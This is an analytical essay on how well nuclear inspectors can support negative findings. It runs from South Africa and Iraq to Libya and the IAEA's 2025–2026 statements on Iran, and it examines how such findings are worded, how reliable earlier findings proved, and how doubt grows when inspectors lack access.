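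The British government treated the IAEA's carefully limited finding as proof that South Africa had disarmed. In February 1995 a member of parliament asked for an investigation into whether South Africa had hidden finished warheads. According to Hansard (1995), the record of parliament, the minister answered that the IAEA had "confirmed" South Africa's status in 1993 and that Britain had no plans to request another investigation.

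The 2010 conclusion came 19 years after South Africa joined the treaty. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that this was the first year the IAEA drew this conclusion about South Africa. South Africa had persuaded most governments long before then, so they had evidently accepted less than proof.

### Iraq's nuclear file

Iraq's first declaration was a few paragraphs long and listed only activities the IAEA already knew about. Iraq also tried to hide or destroy much of the program in 1991 before inspectors could record it. This serious violation later made it harder for Iraq to support a true account.

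The inspectors added to the problem by destroying buildings and equipment before they had examined them properly, because they feared that their mission might end within months. They lost the chance, for example, to trace how Iraq's designs for carbon-fiber centrifuge rotors had developed. When they later asked about such things, Iraqi officials often replied that the inspectors should know what they had destroyed.

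There were also false positives. Kelley reports that several environmental samples appeared to show prohibited work and led to accusations against Iraq, but the IAEA had contaminated the samples itself. In South Africa, inspectors found highly enriched uranium at a test site for explosives and traced it to a workshop that had handled both enriched and natural uranium. An innocent state may have to explain evidence it did not create, and this will be harder for a government that inspectors already distrust.

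Iraq still went far toward accounting for its nuclear program. After Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, it handed over many documents, and the inspectors eventually judged its declaration, by then hundreds of pages long, to be largely complete. Kelley writes that in 2003 Iraq "completely reversed course" and cooperated extensively, and that the IAEA was able to document thoroughly that it had no nuclear program of any kind. The agency itself claimed less in April 2003, when it still wanted two to three more months. Kelley is writing with hindsight, but his account suggests that Iraq could have met the same standard as South Africa, at least for large-scale nuclear work.

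Iraq could have proved that it had disarmed, because much of the nuclear evidence did not depend on whether it had kept good records in 1991. For example, foreign companies had their own sales records, and river samples gave useful evidence that Iraq was not producing plutonium.

### Destroyed weapons in the ground

Inspectors had supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tons of chemical agent, according to *After Non-Detection, What?* (Friend, 2003). The dispute over Iraq's chemical and biological weapons was mostly about what Iraq said it had destroyed by itself in the summer of 1991, with few records and no outside witnesses.

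In early 2003 Iraq tried to assemble evidence that it had destroyed its weapons. It excavated a disposal site for aerial bombs, and by the time Blix reported to the Security Council on 7 March, it had found eight complete bombs as well as fragments. It also proposed to analyze the soil where it said it had dumped anthrax, and suggested a similar test for an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. It had already supplied the names of people who, it said, had taken part in the destruction. But Blix said that UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for private interviews and only ten had accepted its terms, seven of them in the past week.

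Blix welcomed these efforts but told the Council that they could not settle the matter alone. The excavation might at best show how many bombs Iraq had destroyed at that site, and inspectors would still have to find out how many it had made. He had the same reservation about the anthrax, and added that even a good soil measurement would be open to interpretation. He also said cooperation that began three or four months after Resolution 1441 could hardly count as "immediate".

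Iraq's missing anthrax posed a similar difficulty to South Africa's uranium because the missing amount was also a remainder, calculated by subtracting estimated destruction from estimated production. If Iraq had made roughly 10,000 liters (an invented figure) and each estimate was uncertain by 1,000 liters, an honest account could easily show several hundred liters missing. More careful digging would reduce only the error in the destruction estimate.

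The IAEA tolerated a gap in South Africa's accounts that was well within the margin of error, whereas American officials tended to treat gaps in Iraq's accounts as evidence of hidden weapons. This difference was partly justified. South Africa had thousands of operating records that allowed a second calculation, and its scientists could speak freely. Iraq had lied about how much it had produced, so inspectors had reason to doubt its production figures. But although a history of lying makes it more likely that a government is hiding anthrax, a government that really has poured its anthrax away still has no easier way to prove it.

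South Africa had chemical and biological weapons programs as well as a nuclear one, but only its nuclear dismantling underwent international verification, according to *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*. The White House held Iraq to South Africa's example, but that example is no guide to how Iraq could prove it had given up its anthrax and VX.

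### Why Saddam Hussein did not do more

Even if Iraq could not have proved everything, it could have let its scientists talk in private and handed over all its documents much earlier. Commentators have offered several explanations for why it did not.

The best-known explanation is that Saddam wanted his enemies, especially Iran, to believe that he might still have weapons. A few months after the invasion, Friend hypothesized that Saddam might have been engaged in "a monstrous hoax" to keep his power and prestige at little expense. The most direct evidence came in 2004, when Saddam told an FBI interrogator that he had feared Iran discovering Iraq's weakness more than he had feared American retaliation for keeping the inspectors out.

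This is plausible, since the two countries had fought a long war in the 1980s and Iraq had used chemical weapons in it. But Saddam was a prisoner explaining a disastrous decision after the fact, and his answer mainly explains why he kept inspectors out between 1998 and 2002. It fits less well with what Iraq did afterwards. Iraq told the world in December 2002 that it had no such weapons, let inspectors into every site they asked to see, and supplied documents about its purchases. A government that wanted to keep Iran uncertain would have had little reason to do all this.

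Friend also considered whether Saddam had been bluffing to deter an American invasion. Coalition troops had prepared for chemical attacks and were surprised to find no chemical munitions at the forward ammunition depots. Their preparations and surprise show that they believed Iraq might have chemical weapons, but not that Saddam had tried to make them think so.

The evidence is firmer that Iraq was keeping some things for later. Kamel said after his defection that Iraq had destroyed its weapons but kept blueprints, molds and other essentials so it could restart the programs once sanctions ended. In 2003 Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's centrifuge work before 1991, produced drawings and centrifuge parts that he had buried in his garden. He said the regime had ordered him to do so. One set of old parts did not amount to an enrichment program, and Iraq had no active nuclear weapons program.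 But it was withholding things it had a duty to declare, so it was not simply a truthful state that inspectors refused to believe.

Pride and internal politics probably mattered too. Friend thought that Saddam feared the political consequences of appearing to bow to his enemies. Kelley blames much of the early obstruction on Kamel, who had run the centrifuge program and had a strong personal interest in protecting it. Relations with the nuclear inspectors improved after Kamel left, which fits Kelley's account, but Iraq was also trying to limit the damage from whatever Kamel might reveal.

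Iraq may also have doubted that honesty would help, since a full confession might have brought new accusations without ending the sanctions as long as the United States wanted Saddam gone. Friend warned that states under suspicion would be reluctant to accept very intrusive inspections if they believed the United States would attack them whatever the inspectors found. These motives are compatible, and the government may have acted on different ones at different times. All of them undermine the inference, common in 2003, that Iraq would have behaved this way only if it had weapons to hide.

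### Requiring a state to prove a negative

International bodies had traditionally carried the burden of proof, and in practice they treated a state as compliant unless someone caught it cheating. Friend, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute who had worked on nuclear non-proliferation at the US Department of Defense, suggested that states whose behavior was seriously ambiguous should perhaps have to "prove a negative", or at least meet higher standards than others. He also wanted governments to agree on these standards in advance, so that the Security Council would not have to negotiate them again in every crisis.

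This proposal is attractive mainly because it would affect what governments do before a crisis. If a state knows it will have to account for its weapons, it has a good reason to invite witnesses when it destroys them and to keep the paperwork. Iraq did the opposite in 1991. The rule would also discourage bluffing. Friend was also right that it is better to judge a state by whether it can remove reasonable doubt than by guesses about its leader's intentions.

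He raised serious objections himself. Someone would have to define ambiguity, and the Council might never agree that a particular state had met the definition. Governments would probably bring evidence from their intelligence services, and after the American presentation on Iraq he was reluctant to make that standard procedure. The United States might not want to expose its own biological defense work to such a test.

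Another problem is that Friend treats "inability or unwillingness" to remove doubt as equivalent. A state that forbids its scientists to talk is unwilling, but one that burned its records twelve years ago may be unable to remove doubt however much it now wants to cooperate, and punishing it will not bring the records back. Even South Africa would have failed a literal requirement to prove a negative, because its uranium balance could not exclude a hidden stock big enough for two bombs.

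His milder suggestion of higher standards is much more workable, provided they require only what a truthful government can still do. It can open its sites and archives, protect witnesses who speak in private, explain contradictions, and help inspectors find evidence it does not control, such as suppliers' records. Refusing to do any of these would count against it. Any gap that remained after it had done them all would be a reason to keep monitoring, but would not by itself show that the state still had weapons. The standards would also have to specify what the state gains by meeting them, because a government that expects the same punishment either way has little reason to try.

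## How reliable earlier negative findings had been

Other governments had to decide how far to believe inspectors who reported finding nothing in Iraq. The Nuclear Control Institute thought they should be wary of the IAEA, because it had been wrong about Iraq before. The papers it gave the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations quote reassuring statements by agency officials from 1990, 1992 and 1993, and compare each with what came out later. The agency's own reports support most of this account. But the institute treats the statements as one continuous mistake, when one was largely right and the others were wrong in different ways.

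### August 1990: a "solid citizen"

A few weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Jon Jennekens, the IAEA's director of safeguards, called Iraq's cooperation "exemplary" and its record under the Non-Proliferation Treaty that of "a solid citizen". He also said he was not worried that Iraq, under great pressure, would seize the highly enriched uranium in its research reactor fuel to make a bomb, because "such a calculation doesn't make practical sense". Iraq began a crash program to extract that uranium at about the same time, in August or September.

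Jennekens's inspectors knew only the few places Iraq had declared. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a 1998 digest of the agency's reports by the Federation of American Scientists, shows that even after losing the war, Iraq at first declared only 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and the uranium plant at Al Qaim. Iraq left out two electromagnetic enrichment sites, two centrifuge sites, two weapons development sites and the uranium processing plants at Al Jesira.

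The agency had also missed secret plutonium work at a declared site it inspected. In a 1991 IAEA debate, Australia's delegate pointed out that Iraq had secretly produced and separated plutonium in safeguarded facilities. The amount was only about five grams, far too little for a bomb.

Jennekens's assessment was false, and it would have been poorly supported even if it had been true. Inspectors who count reactor fuel can confirm that it is there, but they learn very little about how the government intends to use the fuel or what it is building elsewhere.

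### September 1992: "at zero now"

Two years later Maurizio Zifferero, who led the IAEA's team in Iraq, told reporters that the nuclear program was "at zero now". The Nuclear Control Institute quotes him as adding that it was "totally dormant", and says that Iraq later turned out to have concealed a "continuing" bomb program.

The Los Angeles Times' *Iraqi Nuclear Program Called Harmless* (1992) includes Zifferero's phrase "at zero now" but not "totally dormant", which may come from another account. According to the article, he reasoned that Allied bombing and the inspectors' demolition work had wrecked the plants, and that searches for underground complexes had found nothing. Iraq had also told the agency many times that it had made a high-level political decision to stop. "This we have verified," Zifferero said. He admitted that some details of the centrifuge program were still unclear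 but thought them "not very important".

Zifferero sounded less sure a few days later. According to The Independent's *Nuclear inspector says Iraq is hiding details* (1992), he complained that Iraq would not identify its foreign suppliers, and said intelligence tips pointed to a secret underground plant, though inspectors had found no trace of one. The institute's account omits these reservations.

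Inspectors could see far more in 1992 than in 1990. They had the documents seized in the autumn of 1991, and they could demand access to undeclared sites, though Iraq put its ministries off limits after a standoff in July 1992. But the documents mainly covered electromagnetic enrichment and weapon design. The centrifuge group had worked separately, and Iraq was still hiding that it had been based at Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad.

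Iraq also hid its work on laser enrichment. In October 1991 it denied in writing that it had ever done any. According to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1995), inspectors found this hard to believe but had no evidence to pursue. In May 1994 other governments supplied some evidence, and the agency sent a team that included five laser experts. On the fifth day of their investigation, Iraq admitted that its laser section had received orders in 1981 to work on enrichment. The work had achieved little, and Iraq had scaled it back in 1987.

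None of this shows that Iraq was still trying to build a bomb in 1992. *Nuclear*, a 2004 volume by the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, dates the end of the bomb program to 1991. The institute also wrote of an effort after the Gulf War to refine a warhead for Scud missiles, but the missile work described in the IAEA's 1996 report dates from before that war.

Zifferero was therefore right that the program had stopped, but he claimed more than he could support. Iraq never produced a written decision to abandon the program, so it is hard to see how he could have verified one in 1992. He also had no good reason to call the missing centrifuge details unimportant, because he didn't know what they were.

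About a year later, Robert Kelley, then an inspector, was more careful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq's Nuclear Effort Ended, U.N. Aide Says*. He too said that the program had stopped, and he called reports of a secret plutonium reactor "nonsense". He allowed that Iraq might still be hiding some capability, but he did not think it would be significant.

### The untouched uranium and Kamel's defection

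In May 1993 Hans Blix told journalists in Washington that the Iraqis "never touched" the highly enriched uranium under IAEA safeguards. He took this as a sign that safeguards had worked, since inspectors would have immediately noticed any interference.

Blix had good evidence that the fuel was still there, because inspectors had checked it after the war and accounted for all of it. But they knew nothing of Iraq's plans for it, so he was guessing when he explained why it was still there.

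The agency published a progress report six days before Hussein Kamel reached Jordan on 8 August 1995. In it, the agency repeated its view from April that the scope of Iraq's old program was "well understood", and said that whatever it still did not know was "not likely to affect the overall picture".

Iraqi officials then told the inspectors about the crash program and directed them to a farm that they said belonged to Kamel's family. The inspectors found a large store of documents there. Iraq handed over hundreds of thousands of pages in all, according to an October 1995 report to the Security Council (UN, 1995). By the following summer, the agency had nine kilometers of microfilm and what looked like an almost complete set of the 1,572 technical reports from the main weapons project.

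Iraq had planned to dissolve the reactor fuel, recover the uranium, enrich some of it further in 50 centrifuges and turn it into metal. If everything had worked, Iraq could have had enough uranium for one low-yield bomb by the end of 1991, but Iraqi scientists estimated that they could not have assembled the bomb before the end of 1992. Edwin Lyman, scientific director of the Nuclear Control Institute, calculated that a first bomb did not need the extra enrichment, so the institute thought Iraq could have moved faster.

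The institute was right about Blix's claim. It cites the agency's 1997 report for Iraq's admission that technicians had started cutting the ends off fuel elements when the bombing stopped them. In October 1995 Blix told the Security Council that Iraq had not left the uranium alone "out of respect for legal commitments". The uranium had been "slated for use in a nuclear bomb", and the inspectors' count of it was correct only because air raids destroyed the equipment Iraq needed to carry out the plan.

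Blix also told the Council that the revelations were unlikely to change the agency's 1994 conclusion that it had found and eliminated the essential parts of the program. He was right, since the new material did not lead inspectors to any major plant they had missed. The agency's claim to understand the program's scope was much less accurate. It had not known about the crash program, and the new documents and interviews showed that Iraq had understated its work on an advanced centrifuge and on a missile to carry the bomb. Even when an agency can reasonably say that it has found all the large buildings, it cannot know whether the documents it hasn't seen are important.

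### 1997 and 2003: the Iraq Survey Group's test

The October 1997 report drew on this new archive and on much more fieldwork. By the summer of 1996 inspectors had carried out more than 600 monitoring inspections, mostly unannounced. They found nothing prohibited on more than 40 joint visits with UNSCOM to sites that merely had suitable equipment (IAEA, 1997). The agency concluded that there was no indication of any remaining capability of practical significance, and listed what it could not exclude.

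The Iraq Survey Group found "no evidence to suggest concerted efforts to restart the program" after 1991. Its conclusion deserves more weight than the earlier ones because the group had access that no UN inspector had. After Saddam Hussein's government fell, the group's teams worked without Iraqi minders and questioned senior officials and scientists who no longer answered to him, including Jafar Dhia Jafar, the former head of the weapons program.

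They could also read files that Iraq had never meant outsiders to see. At the headquarters of the intelligence service, one team found a May 2001 letter in which the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi reported that it had turned down a Ugandan businessman's offer to sell uranium. If Iraq had written the letter to impress inspectors, it would presumably have shown it to them.

The group's verdict is itself a negative finding, and the evidence for it has gaps. Charles Duelfer, who led the group when it reported, told senators that Saddam's government had avoided keeping written records, according to PBS (2004). Looters had damaged most of the factories that once supported electromagnetic enrichment. Friend noted that captured officials might still have denied everything because they feared retribution. But the American government badly wanted to find weapons, so the searchers had little reason to overlook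 a program.

By this verdict, the 1997 conclusion was true, and the evidence mostly supported it as worded. The agency's reservations were also justified. In 1998 it wrote that it was prudent to assume that Iraq had kept documents and "specimens of important components", and Mahdi Obeidi had buried such items in his garden. Iraq did not have the small active program that the Nuclear Control Institute had assumed.

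The March 2003 finding was also true, and it was well supported as an account of what the inspectors had found so far, which is all the agency claimed.

### Libya

Inspectors missed a program in Libya as well as in Iraq. Libya had been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1975, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared research center at Tajoura. In December 2003, after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, Libya announced that it had been pursuing nuclear weapons and would stop. It had imported uranium without declaring it and had bought centrifuge equipment and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it was still far from having a weapon.

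Inspectors in Libya, much like those in Iraq before 1991, checked declared material and had no broad right to look elsewhere. Their reports on that material could therefore be accurate while the program grew at other sites. The inspectors had not tested whether Libya had a weapons program, so their reports could not establish that it had none.

Western intelligence services had penetrated Khan's network and knew about Libya's purchases before the inspectors did. In the same year they were badly wrong about Iraq. Neither case justifies a general rule of trusting intelligence over inspections, or the reverse.

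### What the sound findings had behind them

| Finding on Iraq | Access to undeclared sites | Iraqi documents | Time spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990: good treaty record | None | Official declarations | Years of routine visits | False |
| 1992: program at zero | Wide, but no ministries | Seized files, few on centrifuges | About 16 months | True but under-supported |
| 1993: uranium untouched | Wide | Nothing on the crash program | Two years | Amount correct, explanation false |
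| 1997: no significant capability left | Wide | Nearly all the main project's technical reports | More than six years | True and mostly supported |
| 2003: no sign of a revival | Every site requested | The old archive plus recent purchasing records | Under four months after a long gap | True but unfinished |

Access to undeclared sites made the biggest difference. Without it, the agency learned almost nothing about Iraq's secret program from years of inspections before 1991. But access was not enough. By 1993 inspectors could go nearly anywhere and still did not know what Iraq had planned to do with its reactor fuel, because a plan leaves little to see in a building.

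Inspectors needed documents for that, and documents also let them check other evidence. In 1995 an anonymous source produced five papers, supposedly official Iraqi documents from 1993 and 1994, as proof that Iraq had restarted its program. The IAEA compared their wording and layout with the files it had seized in 1991, interviewed people named in them, and took environmental samples. It concluded that the papers were not authentic and that there was no credible evidence of the activities they described. The Iraq Survey Group's findings later supported this conclusion. The forgeries would have been much harder for the agency to recognize without the seized files.

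Outside information helped inspectors find things that neither visits nor Iraqi files had revealed. They learned of the laser work only because other governments passed on what they knew. In 1994 the agency learned from public sources that Iraq had ordered a machine for making centrifuge rotors. With help from other governments, it traced the machine in November 1995 to Jordan, where it had been since July 1991. Inspectors depended heavily on such leads. An official quoted in the Wisconsin Project's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* said he would send in a team every week, "but I don't know where to tell them to go". Tips can also be wrong, as the one about the underground plant apparently was.

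Time mattered because it gave inspectors a chance to get these other things. UNSCOM told the Council in late 1995 that without Iraq's new admissions, it would have needed "considerable periods of time" to clear up its concerns (UN, 1995). Iraq made those admissions because Kamel fell out with his father-in-law's government, so the 1997 finding was better than the earlier ones partly by luck. If Kamel had stayed in Iraq, the agency might well have reached the same conclusion on much less evidence.

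### Why this record gives no error rate

The chance that inspectors miss a program can be estimated only from cases in which one existed, not from all of these findings. Iraq had no program in 1992, 1997 or 2003, so the IAEA's correct statements in those years don't show whether it would have found one.

That leaves Iraq before 1991 and Libya, whose secret programs the agency missed. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate of how often the agency detects such programs. A system that caught half of them would still miss two in a row a quarter of the time. Adding North Korea, where inspectors in 1992 found evidence that the country had separated more plutonium than it declared, would raise the detection rate from zero to one in three.

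After 1991, the agency also began to take environmental samples and collect information on states' nuclear imports, so its failures in the 1980s are a poor guide to what it could do in 2003. The later findings about Iraq are not independent of each other, because they concern the same country and largely the same question. If Iraq stopped its program in 1991, that one fact makes all of them true.

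Iraq did have small hidden items, so there is better evidence of how reliably inspectors found them. Inspectors missed Kamel's documents for four years and Obeidi's centrifuge parts for twelve, and they confirmed the laser work only after a tip. This is a poor record, though it is consistent with the agency's warning that it could not rule out such items.

### True findings and warranted ones

A finding can be true without being warranted. It is warranted if the evidence behind it is strong enough, which depends largely on whether the inspectors would probably have noticed if the finding were false. Zifferero's statement was true, but he would very likely have said the same thing if a few engineers had been testing a centrifuge in a Baghdad workshop in 1992.

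The IAEA's success in 2003 does not prove that its standard of evidence was the right one. An official who announced in 1990, 1992, 1997 and 2003, without looking at any evidence, that Iraq had no nuclear weapons program would have been wrong once and right three times. The IAEA did no better on that question, although by 1997 its evidence was far stronger. Judging the standard requires examining what the inspectors did and what they would have been likely to miss.

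The same applies to people who warned of hidden programs. The Nuclear Control Institute was right about Iraq in 1990 and wrong in 1998, but its 1990 argument was also better. Iraq's reactor fuel justified the 1990 warning, even if Iraq had never tried to divert it. In 1998 the institute listed missing drawings and parts, which would have been missing whether or not anyone in Iraq was still working on a bomb.

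## How to word a negative finding, and who judges the remaining doubt

Governments seldom see the evidence behind a finding. They have to work out from a sentence or two how hard the inspectors looked and what they could have missed. The IAEA leaves governments to decide, as a policy judgement, how much doubt to accept, but they can do this well only if the wording makes clear how much doubt remains.

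### The IAEA's two annual conclusions

Every year the IAEA publishes its conclusions about each state where it applied safeguards. For most states, it concludes either that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities or, more strongly, that *all* nuclear material did. The agency calls the stronger finding the "broader conclusion".

To draw the weaker conclusion, the agency needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which a state declares all its nuclear material and lets inspectors check it. The inspectors must then find no sign that the state has diverted any of it. For the broader conclusion, the state must also have an additional protocol in force, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The agency must then evaluate everything it knows about the country and find no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in it.

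In 2024, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force and 137 of them also had additional protocols, according to the IAEA's summary. The agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137. For another 61 it drew only the weaker one, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), Energy Jobline's copy of the same summary, also lists 31 states with no protocol in force, for which the agency can offer at most the weaker conclusion. EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), a speech for the European Union to the agency's Board of Governors, gives almost the same figures for 2025, with 75 broader conclusions and 63 evaluations still open.

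The agency draws no conclusion about a few states. These states have little or no nuclear material and still use an old form of agreement that excuses them from giving the agency an initial report on what they hold. They are probably harmless, but the agency has no inventory to check.

Every year the agency finds no indication of secret work in some 75 countries and draws the "broader conclusion" that all their nuclear material is in peaceful use. This is a bolder step than it looks, because "no indication" is not the same as "no existence", as ElBaradei warned in 1998. The step is defensible when inspectors have wide access and little prior reason for suspicion. But the agency gives no estimate of how likely its evaluation was to uncover a hidden program.

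The agency has not announced a secret program in any of the 63 unfinished cases, but it withholds the broader conclusion because it is still looking. The phrase "no evidence" alone would not distinguish these states from those that have received the conclusion.

The agency can also withhold the conclusion even when the state is not to blame. It could not draw the conclusion for Ukraine in 2025 because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some declared material. The EU noted that the inspectors had found nothing in Ukraine to suggest a proliferation concern.

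### Three things the IAEA cannot say about Iran

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. It signed an additional protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force, and in February 2021 it ended its voluntary application of the protocol. Since then the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has repeatedly told governments that it is "not in a position" to give assurance about Iran. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, the IAEA's June 2026 report to its Board, uses the phrase and its variants for three separate gaps.

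| What the IAEA cannot do | What it lacks | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Give "credible assurance" that Iran has no undeclared material or activities | The access and information of the additional protocol, since February 2021 | Iran applies the protocol |
| Give assurance that the program is "exclusively peaceful" | Answers about nuclear material and work at undeclared sites | Iran helps to resolve the open questions |
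| Conclude that Iran has not diverted declared material | Reports on the facilities bombed in June 2025, and access to them | Iran supplies both |

When the agency says it cannot give "credible assurance", it is not accusing the state of anything, because the same would be true of any state without a protocol. The phrase "exclusively peaceful" is more pointed, because inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at places Iran never declared, and Iran had not explained them credibly. The agency was already using this wording in 2024 (UN News, *Iran's uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access*, 2024). The gap in knowledge about declared material is the most serious, because inspectors had seen that material and know it existed.

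One strength of all three statements is that Iran can tell what it would have to do to change them. But someone who hears only that the agency "cannot provide assurance" can't tell which of the three is meant, or whether inspectors have found anything suspicious.

### The 2015 assessment

The agency had given a fuller answer about weapons work in December 2015, as part of a settlement over Iran's past. Xinhua's *No credible evidence on Iran's atomic bomb plan after 2009* (2015) reported that Yukiya Amano, then the agency's head, had said beforehand that the answer would not be "yes or no".

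The agency judged three periods separately. Before the end of 2003, Iran had an organization suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive. Some activities continued after 2003, but not as a coordinated effort. After 2009 the agency had "no credible indications" of such activities. It also judged that the work had not gone beyond "feasibility and scientific studies" and acquiring some relevant skills and capabilities, according to the text in USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*.

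This is much more useful than a verdict on whether Iran "had a program". But it was a judgement on the evidence then available, and more emerged later. In 2018 Israel displayed documents taken from an Iranian archive, and the next day an IAEA spokesperson repeated the 2015 assessment (IAEA (2018)). By June 2025 the agency had investigated further sites, and its head, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that three of them had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material (IAEA (2025)).

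That conclusion fits poorly with another sentence from December 2015, in which the IAEA reported no credible indications that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with possible weapons work. The sentence may have been accurate when the agency wrote it, but it would have been wrong to treat it as a permanent clearance.

### June 2025

On 31 May 2025 the agency reported "no credible indications" of an ongoing, undeclared structured program in Iran. On 12 June its Board of 35 governments found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

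During and just after the fighting, interviewers kept asking Grossi whether Iran had been building a bomb. His answers differed, though they may have seemed alike. He told Sky News that the agency "could not affirm" any systematic effort to make a nuclear weapon. He told Fox News, in *IAEA chief on alarming state of Iran's nuclear program*, that the agency had no "tangible proof" of a program or plan. By 29 June he was saying "We didn't see a program that was aiming in that direction", according to TASS's *IAEA experts saw no signs of creating nuclear weapons by Iran*, though he added that Iran had left very important questions unanswered.

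Only the last of these describes what a search found, and it includes a limit. An agency that had never looked could truthfully say it "could not affirm", and one with strong circumstantial evidence could still say it had "no tangible proof".

Both news coverage and specialist analysis dropped these distinctions. Ukrainian News' *IAEA does not believe Iran was trying to build nuclear weapons* quotes "could not affirm" accurately, but its headline presents the phrase as a statement of what the agency believes. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* quotes "no credible indications" and then refers to the agency's assessment that Iran "is not currently pursuing" an illicit weapons program, which is a stronger claim.

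In October 2025 Grossi told Rudaw, a Kurdish broadcaster, that "there is no nuclear weapon program because we have been inspecting", but inspectors had by then been shut out of the bombed sites for more than four months. He also said that doubts grow if inspectors are not there, which was easier to defend.

### One report, two readings

A week after the May 2025 report, Iran's atomic energy organization announced that the absence of credible evidence of a military dimension reaffirmed that Iran's program was peaceful, according to *Iran says latest IAEA report attests to peaceful nature* (2025) from Press TV, part of Iranian state television. The Board had the same report when it found Iran in non-compliance. In its IAEA resolution, the Board complained that Iran had cleaned up suspect locations and repeatedly failed to explain the uranium particles, and found that the agency was "not able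 to verify" that there had been no diversion.

Each reading relies on half of the report. Iran treated the failure to find a program as proof that none existed, although Iran had restricted the search. The Board was right that Iran had not met its obligations, but an inability to verify is not evidence of a bomb. Governments that cited the resolution as such evidence would have been making the same mistake Rumsfeld made in January 2003.

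After the attack, Iran's foreign ministry accused Grossi of hiding the truth in a report that Israel used as a pretext, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. Grossi replied on CNN that military action was a political decision and had nothing to do with the agency's reports. He was right about who decides, but his defense is less convincing because he must have known that governments would use the reports to justify their actions. He could not have prevented this, but he could have made misuse harder by putting "no credible indications" and the limits on access in the same sentence from the start.

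He did put them together the next time. On 3 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel had begun a second and larger war, he posted that there had been "no evidence of Iran building a nuclear bomb", but that its uranium stockpile and its refusal of full access were of serious concern (Vakulyuk (2026), in *IAEA says no evidence Iran is building a nuclear bomb*). He also repeated the usual sentence about "exclusively peaceful". Even so, Mishra (2026), in *'No Evidence Of Iran Building Nuclear Bomb'*, presented the post mainly as a rebuttal of the American case for war.

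### How a finding decays without access

Two weeks later an interviewer asked Grossi whether he had seen evidence that Iran was close to a bomb. He answered, "We cannot have evidence when we are not being given the access" (Frontline's *Rafael Grossi*, 2026). This answer describes the agency's position better than the post of 3 March, because inspectors had not searched the bombed sites since June 2025.

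The damage is clearest for the uranium. Before the first war, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. In June 2026 the agency wrote that it could not provide any information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. It also had no current count of centrifuges, because it had lacked access to the workshops that make them since February 2021. Since the second war began, inspectors had been able to visit only one of the 22 declared facilities, the Bushehr power station.

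Grossi was less guarded in conversation. In May 2026 he told an audience that the uranium was "still where it was last year", in tunnels at Isfahan (Milken Institute's *A Conversation with International Atomic Energy Agency Director-General Rafael Mariano Grossi* (2026)). He had some basis for this because the agency and others had been watching the site, but satellite pictures had also shown regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance in February. When his host asked whether he believed Iranian officials who denied wanting a bomb, he said that it didn't matter what he believed, because "This needs to be verified", a standard he could also have applied to his claim about the uranium.

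The press sometimes drops the date as well. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that, according to the agency, Iran "maintains" a stockpile of 440.9 kg. That figure is an estimate for 13 June 2025, and the agency does not know whether it is still accurate. The article does explain that inspectors have been unable to verify the stockpile since the bombing.

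A little arithmetic shows why the date matters so much. Let $q$ be the probability, just after the last inspection, that a state has diverted material, and let $h$ be the chance in any later month that it does so. After $t$ months without access, the probability that it has diverted some is

$$1 - (1 - q)(1 - h)^t$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two governments both put $q$ at 2% on the day the inspectors leave, but one puts the monthly chance at 1% and the other at 5%. By mid-November 2026, inspectors had been away from the bombed sites for 17 months. After that long, the first government should put the probability at 17% and the second at 59%. The formula ignores satellites and spies, which would slow the divergence, but it shows why the agency normally wants to check such material every month.

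A facility that inspectors have never seen leaves even more doubt. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that day. Grossi told Frontline that the site might be "an empty hole" or a plant already fitted with centrifuges. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location in November 2026.

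Governments disagree about what to infer from Iran's refusal. At the Board's meeting that month, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that the attacks had stopped the inspections, so blaming Iran reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran also told the agency it feared that what inspectors learned would not stay confidential. Washington was then offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program.

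Iran's argument is partly right about what its refusal reveals. In peacetime, a state that bars inspectors from its enriched uranium is probably hiding something. A state that expects more air strikes has another reason to keep the location of its uranium secret, whether or not it wants a bomb, so its refusal is weaker evidence of a weapons program. But as with Ukraine, inspectors still cannot verify material they have not seen, even if somebody else is to blame for their lack of access.

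### How American intelligence separates probability from confidence

Intelligence agencies also have to word negative findings, and the American ones have standardized their wording more than the IAEA has. They distinguish how likely something is from how good the evidence for that judgement is. Two analysts may both put the chance of a secret program at 10%, one after years of inspections and the other on little more than a hunch. A new satellite picture should change the second analyst's estimate much more than the first's. Confidence levels are meant to convey this difference.

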